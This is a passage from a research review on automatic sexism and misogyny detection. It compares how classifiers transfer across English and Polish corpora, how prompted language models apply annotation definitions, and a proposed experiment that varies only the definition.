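| HateCheck sentences about women | 373 | 136 | 73% |

The paper describes the EXIST posts as the whole corpus, but the 2021 edition alone has 11,345 posts, so the paper probably used only that edition's English training tweets.

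The main question was how much training data a classifier needs. Randomly removing up to half of the training posts made little difference on the combined corpus, and the results were similar on EXIST and the Reddit corpus. Together with Nejadgholi and Kiritchenko's result, this suggests that corpus size matters less than the other causes of a drop in performance, at least for corpora with many thousands of posts.

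Bandyopadhyay and colleagues also ranked the training posts by three measures of how hard they were for the classifier, then removed the hardest or the easiest. With one measure, removing hard posts gave better results on EXIST than removing posts at random. A difference in definitions might explain this. One of the hardest posts for BERT calls the politician Sessions a "pussy" and is labelled "sexist", in line with the EDOS rule on slurs aimed at men. Training on such posts could cause errors on EXIST if its annotators treated these slurs differently. Removing the easiest 20% by the same measure eliminated almost all the sexist posts, and scores fell sharply. Anyone who shortens a training set should therefore check the share of each class afterwards.

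The classifiers did poorly on HateCheck. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues suggest that the classifiers had learned to associate the word "woman" with sexism. Every test sentence is about women, so that association would not help tell them apart. A program that flagged all 509 sentences would have a macro-F1 of 0.42. HateCheck also includes deliberately difficult sentences with misspellings, which may have lowered the scores too.

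Because the study always combined the two training corpora, it cannot show whether EDOS transfers better than Samory and colleagues' tweets, or which of the two definitions is closer to that of EXIST.

### General hate and misogyny in Polish

The studies from 2019 to 2024 used support vector machines, small recurrent networks and BERT, so their scores don't show what current models can do. The questions remain open, and Gajewska studied them again in 2026 using Polish comments. One training corpus was BAN-PL, which contains harmful and harmless posts from the social network Wykop. The other was Gajewska's own corpus of Facebook comments about Anna Lewandowska, with "misogyny" and "gender stereotyping" merged into one class. The table gives macro-F1 scores.

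| Classifier | Trained on | Tested on BAN-PL | Tested on misogyny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish BERT | BAN-PL | 0.875 | 0.568 |
| Polish BERT | misogyny | – | 0.753 |
| HerBERT | BAN-PL | 0.830 | 0.507 |
| HerBERT | misogyny | – | 0.760 |
| HerBERT-Guard | safety data | 0.749 | 0.686 |
| Bielik-Guard | safety data | 0.875 | 0.632 |

Gajewska measures the drop along the row, from 0.875 to 0.568 for Polish BERT, and calls the difference of 0.307 the transfer gap. Part of that gap arises because the misogyny comments are harder to classify, even for a classifier trained on them. Down the column, where the classifiers are tested on the same comments, the gap is 0.185. This is still large, which supports the conclusion that a good score on general hate does not guarantee a good score on misogyny.

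The reason for the gap is less clear. The two training sets were of similar size, so size is an unlikely cause, but they differed in platform, topic, definition and source of labels all at once. A simple failure to recognise misogyny also seems unlikely, because two models trained on the same posts made different errors. The published scores imply that Polish BERT missed about 49 of the 85 misogynous or stereotyping comments in the test set, while HerBERT missed only about 24 but wrongly flagged 59 of the 89 neutral ones. A useful control would be to relabel the posts about women in BAN-PL under Gajewska's definition. If classifiers trained on BAN-PL did well against the new labels, the definition could not be the main problem.

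HerBERT-Guard and Bielik-Guard are safety classifiers trained to recognise several kinds of harmful text, including hate. Neither was trained on the two corpora. Gajewska concludes that this broader training transfers better, and HerBERT-Guard's lead over plain HerBERT is convincing. But HerBERT-Guard was probably also trained on far more text than the 800 BAN-PL posts used to train plain HerBERT, so breadth may not explain the lead.

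With only 174 test comments, smaller differences are uncertain. HerBERT trained on misogyny beats HerBERT-Guard by about 11 comments, which could be chance. The reported training, validation and test sets add up to 1,041 comments, but the corpus has 867. The 693 training comments probably include the 174 validation comments. If instead the same comments were used for validation and testing, the scores of the classifiers trained on misogyny would be slightly too high.

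### Putting the definition in the prompt

A large language model can classify posts without a training corpus. The researcher puts a scheme's definitions and the post in a prompt, and the model outputs a label. If models followed the definitions closely, one model could label posts under the EXIST scheme in one run and the EDOS scheme in the next.

Alajmi and Pergola tested several models on the EXIST 2025 tweets with simple prompts and no training on the corpus. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had an F1 of 0.70 for the sexist class, and three open models scored between 0.69 and 0.71. A much smaller model, Llama 3.2 with three billion parameters, reached 0.76 after training on EXIST tweets, and 0.81 when they also adjusted the training for rare and difficult posts.

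The prompted models may have scored lower because they applied the ordinary meaning of "sexist". EXIST also applies the label to tweets that report or criticise sexism, which make up about 40% of the sexist tweets with an agreed intention. A model that flagged every directly sexist tweet and nothing else would have a precision of 1, a recall of about 0.60 and an F1 of about 0.75. Researchers could check for this by comparing a model's recall on direct, reported and judgemental tweets.

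Alajmi and Pergola raised their result to 0.82 by sending uncertain tweets to a simulated debate. A language model plays several roles, including a linguist, a psychologist, a victim of sexism and a layperson. Each role gives an opinion and responds to the others, and another model then decides. On EDOS, the debate raised macro-F1 by 3.9 points for "sexist or not" and by about one point for the four categories. These gains don't show that the models followed a definition, because a simulated layperson may apply the everyday idea of sexism that a definition is meant to replace.

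Gajewska asked two Polish language models, PLLuM and Bielik, to choose between misogyny, stereotyping and neutral, and included definitions in the prompt. Their accuracy was 0.52 and 0.43 respectively, while always answering "neutral" would give about 0.51. HerBERT-Guard reached 0.78 after training on the corpus. The definitions in the prompt differ slightly from those of the corpus. For instance, the prompt restricts stereotyping to *negative* characteristics and adds that misogyny often serves to punish women who break with traditional roles.

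More powerful models did better with written guidelines. GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3, which labelled Gajewska's corpus, agreed with an expert on 79 and 73 of 100 comments (kappas of 0.60 and 0.53). This agreement is in the range that human annotators reach on ArMIS and MuDAS. Because the two models supplied the labels, a classifier's score on this corpus largely measures how well it reproduces their judgement.

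*Explaining Matters* used GPT-4o to write variations of EDOS posts from the five rarest vectors, with or without the vector's definition in the prompt. It then trained a group of classifiers on the original and new posts and scored them by macro-F1.

| Classes | No extra posts | Extra posts, no definition | Extra posts, with definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (sexist or not) | 0.860 | 0.878 | 0.877 |
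| 4 (categories) | 0.703 | 0.705 | 0.728 |
| 11 (vectors) | 0.521 | 0.560 | 0.602 |

The definitions made no difference for "sexist or not" but added four points for the eleven vectors. GPT-4o can probably recognise sexism in general without a definition, but is unlikely to separate "descriptive attacks" from "immutable gender differences" where EDOS does. The comparison shows that a definition can improve training material, but not whether a model would change its labels if the definition changed.

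### Changing only the definition

None of these three studies reports giving one model the same posts under two competing definitions. An experiment to do so would have four steps:

1. Collect posts on which the written schemes disagree, such as women's reports of harassment and slurs aimed at men. Add clear cases on which they agree, such as open insults to women and posts about the weather.
2. Show the model each post in separate runs, with the EXIST definition, the EDOS definition, a reworded version of each, and no definition at all.
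3. In half of the runs, replace "sexist" and "not sexist" with neutral names such as "A" and "B", so that the model cannot rely on the everyday meaning of the words.
4. Count how often the label changes when the definitions require it, and how often it changes when they do not.

Suppose the posts include 100 reports of harassment, which are sexist under EXIST but not under EDOS. If a model flags 90 of them with the EXIST definition and 10 with the EDOS one, it is following the definitions. If it flags 55 and 45, it is mostly applying a built-in notion of sexism, especially if rewording a definition changes nearly as many labels as switching definitions does.

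Unlike Pamungkas and colleagues' grid, this design isolates the effect of the definition, because the posts, platform, topics and model stay the same. The posts should be new, because models may have seen published corpora and their labels during training. Researchers should derive the correct labels from the written rules, since the labels in EXIST and EDOS partly reflect how annotators interpreted those rules.

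The results may be disappointing. Khurana and colleagues found in *DefVerify* that classifiers trained on a corpus often failed to follow that corpus's definition, even on simple sentences. Prompted models have the advantage of receiving the definition directly, but they have also learned an idea of sexism in training, which will conflict with unusual rules such as EXIST's rule on reports of sexism.
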